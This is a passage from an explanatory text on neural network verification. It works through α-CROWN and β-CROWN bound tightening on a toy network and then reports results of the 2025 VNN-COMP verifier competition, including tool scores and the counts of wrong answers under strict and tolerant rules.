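Suppose the search starts from Wong and Kolter's choice of α = 1/2, where the bound is −1. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent lowers α to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0, where it has to stop. The bound rises to −0.6, −0.2 and finally 0, the true minimum.

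α-CROWN also tunes the lines that determine the ranges of hidden neurons. It cannot pass the convex relaxation barrier, however, and no choice of α lowers the toy network's upper bound of 3. For that, the solver has to split neurons.

A split also restricts the input. If z1 is on, x1 + x2 must be at least 0, but an ordinary backward pass doesn't use this constraint. Suppose both toy neurons are on and we want a lower bound on their sum, which is now 2·x1. The minimum of 2·x1 over the whole square is −2, which is a worse bound than the 0 we had before splitting. But this minimum occurs only at x1 = −1, where the two neurons can't both be on.

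β-CROWN brings the restrictions back with a multiplier for each split. For any β1 and β2 that are not negative, the inputs that belong to this case satisfy

2·x1 ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2),

because both terms in brackets are at least 0. We can now minimize the right-hand side over the whole square. Multipliers of 0 give −2, multipliers of 1/2 give −1, and multipliers of 1 give 0, which is exact. This is weak duality again. Once the solver has split every unstable ReLU, each case is a linear program, and the best multipliers give its exact answer. An incomplete bound has thus become the inner step of a complete solver.

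The verifier now also adds inequalities to tighten the bounds, and it can split activation functions other than ReLU. For smaller networks, it passes α-CROWN's ranges to a mixed-integer solver. A 2025 addition discards the parts of a case that can't contain a violation. The team says this can more than halve the running time on problems about the stability of neural-network controllers.

### The 2025 competition

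VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verifiers. In 2025, seven tools completed it on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 16 problem sets, each worth up to 100 points. A tool earned points for each correct proof or counterexample it produced within the time limit, and lost 15 times as many for a wrong answer. Wooding (2026) announced the next contest, to be held in Lisbon in July 2026, in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

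In 2025, rounding errors made some counterexamples violate the specification on one machine but not on another, so the organizers scored the results twice. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it worked exactly on the organizers' machine, while the tolerant rule allowed an error of one millionth.

| Tool | Main approach | Score, strict rule | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict rule | Wrong or unsupported answers, tolerant rule |
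|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | abstract interpretation | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | propagation of sets | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | propagation of sets | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
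| SobolBox | sampling | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

Under the tolerant rule, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600, the maximum, so no tool beat it on any of the 16 problem sets. The winning team had proposed four of those sets, but this doesn't explain its lead, since α,β-CROWN was also unbeaten on the other 12.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds computed on GPUs, combined with branch and bound. Researchers reached this design from different directions. NeuralSAT is structured like an SMT solver, as Reluplex was, and uses approximate bounds to rule out cases. PyRAT comes from abstract interpretation, as ETH Zurich's work did, and splits ReLUs while computing bounds on a GPU. A researcher's background therefore predicts their choice of method less well in 2025 than it did in 2017.

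SobolBox samples inputs, improves the most extreme results by local optimization, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists, and the tool's developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. Under the tolerant rule, the organizers judged 437 of its answers wrong or unsupported. Several tools that do compute bounds also gave wrong or unsupported answers, so a sound method does not guarantee correct software. In the long term, the organizers want to require solvers to produce a proof whenever they claim that no violation exists.

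Two of the problem sets test for such errors. One contains counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. The other encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks, using an approach similar to the one in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof, so the organizers know the right answers in advance. Another set, in the extended track, shows how much difficulty comes from unstable neurons alone. Its designers rewrote existing networks to make stable neurons unstable, which made the networks harder to verify without changing what they compute.

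The competition provides weaker evidence about networks that were not trained to be verified. The two CIFAR-100 networks have up to 19 convolutional layers, far more than the 2018 networks, but their developers trained them using CROWN bounds. The organizers also set much shorter time limits than the early papers did. Each problem on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks has a limit of 116 seconds, while Reluplex needed hours for many of those problems.

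The extended track includes VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. It also includes two vision transformers, a more recent architecture. They have at most three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.
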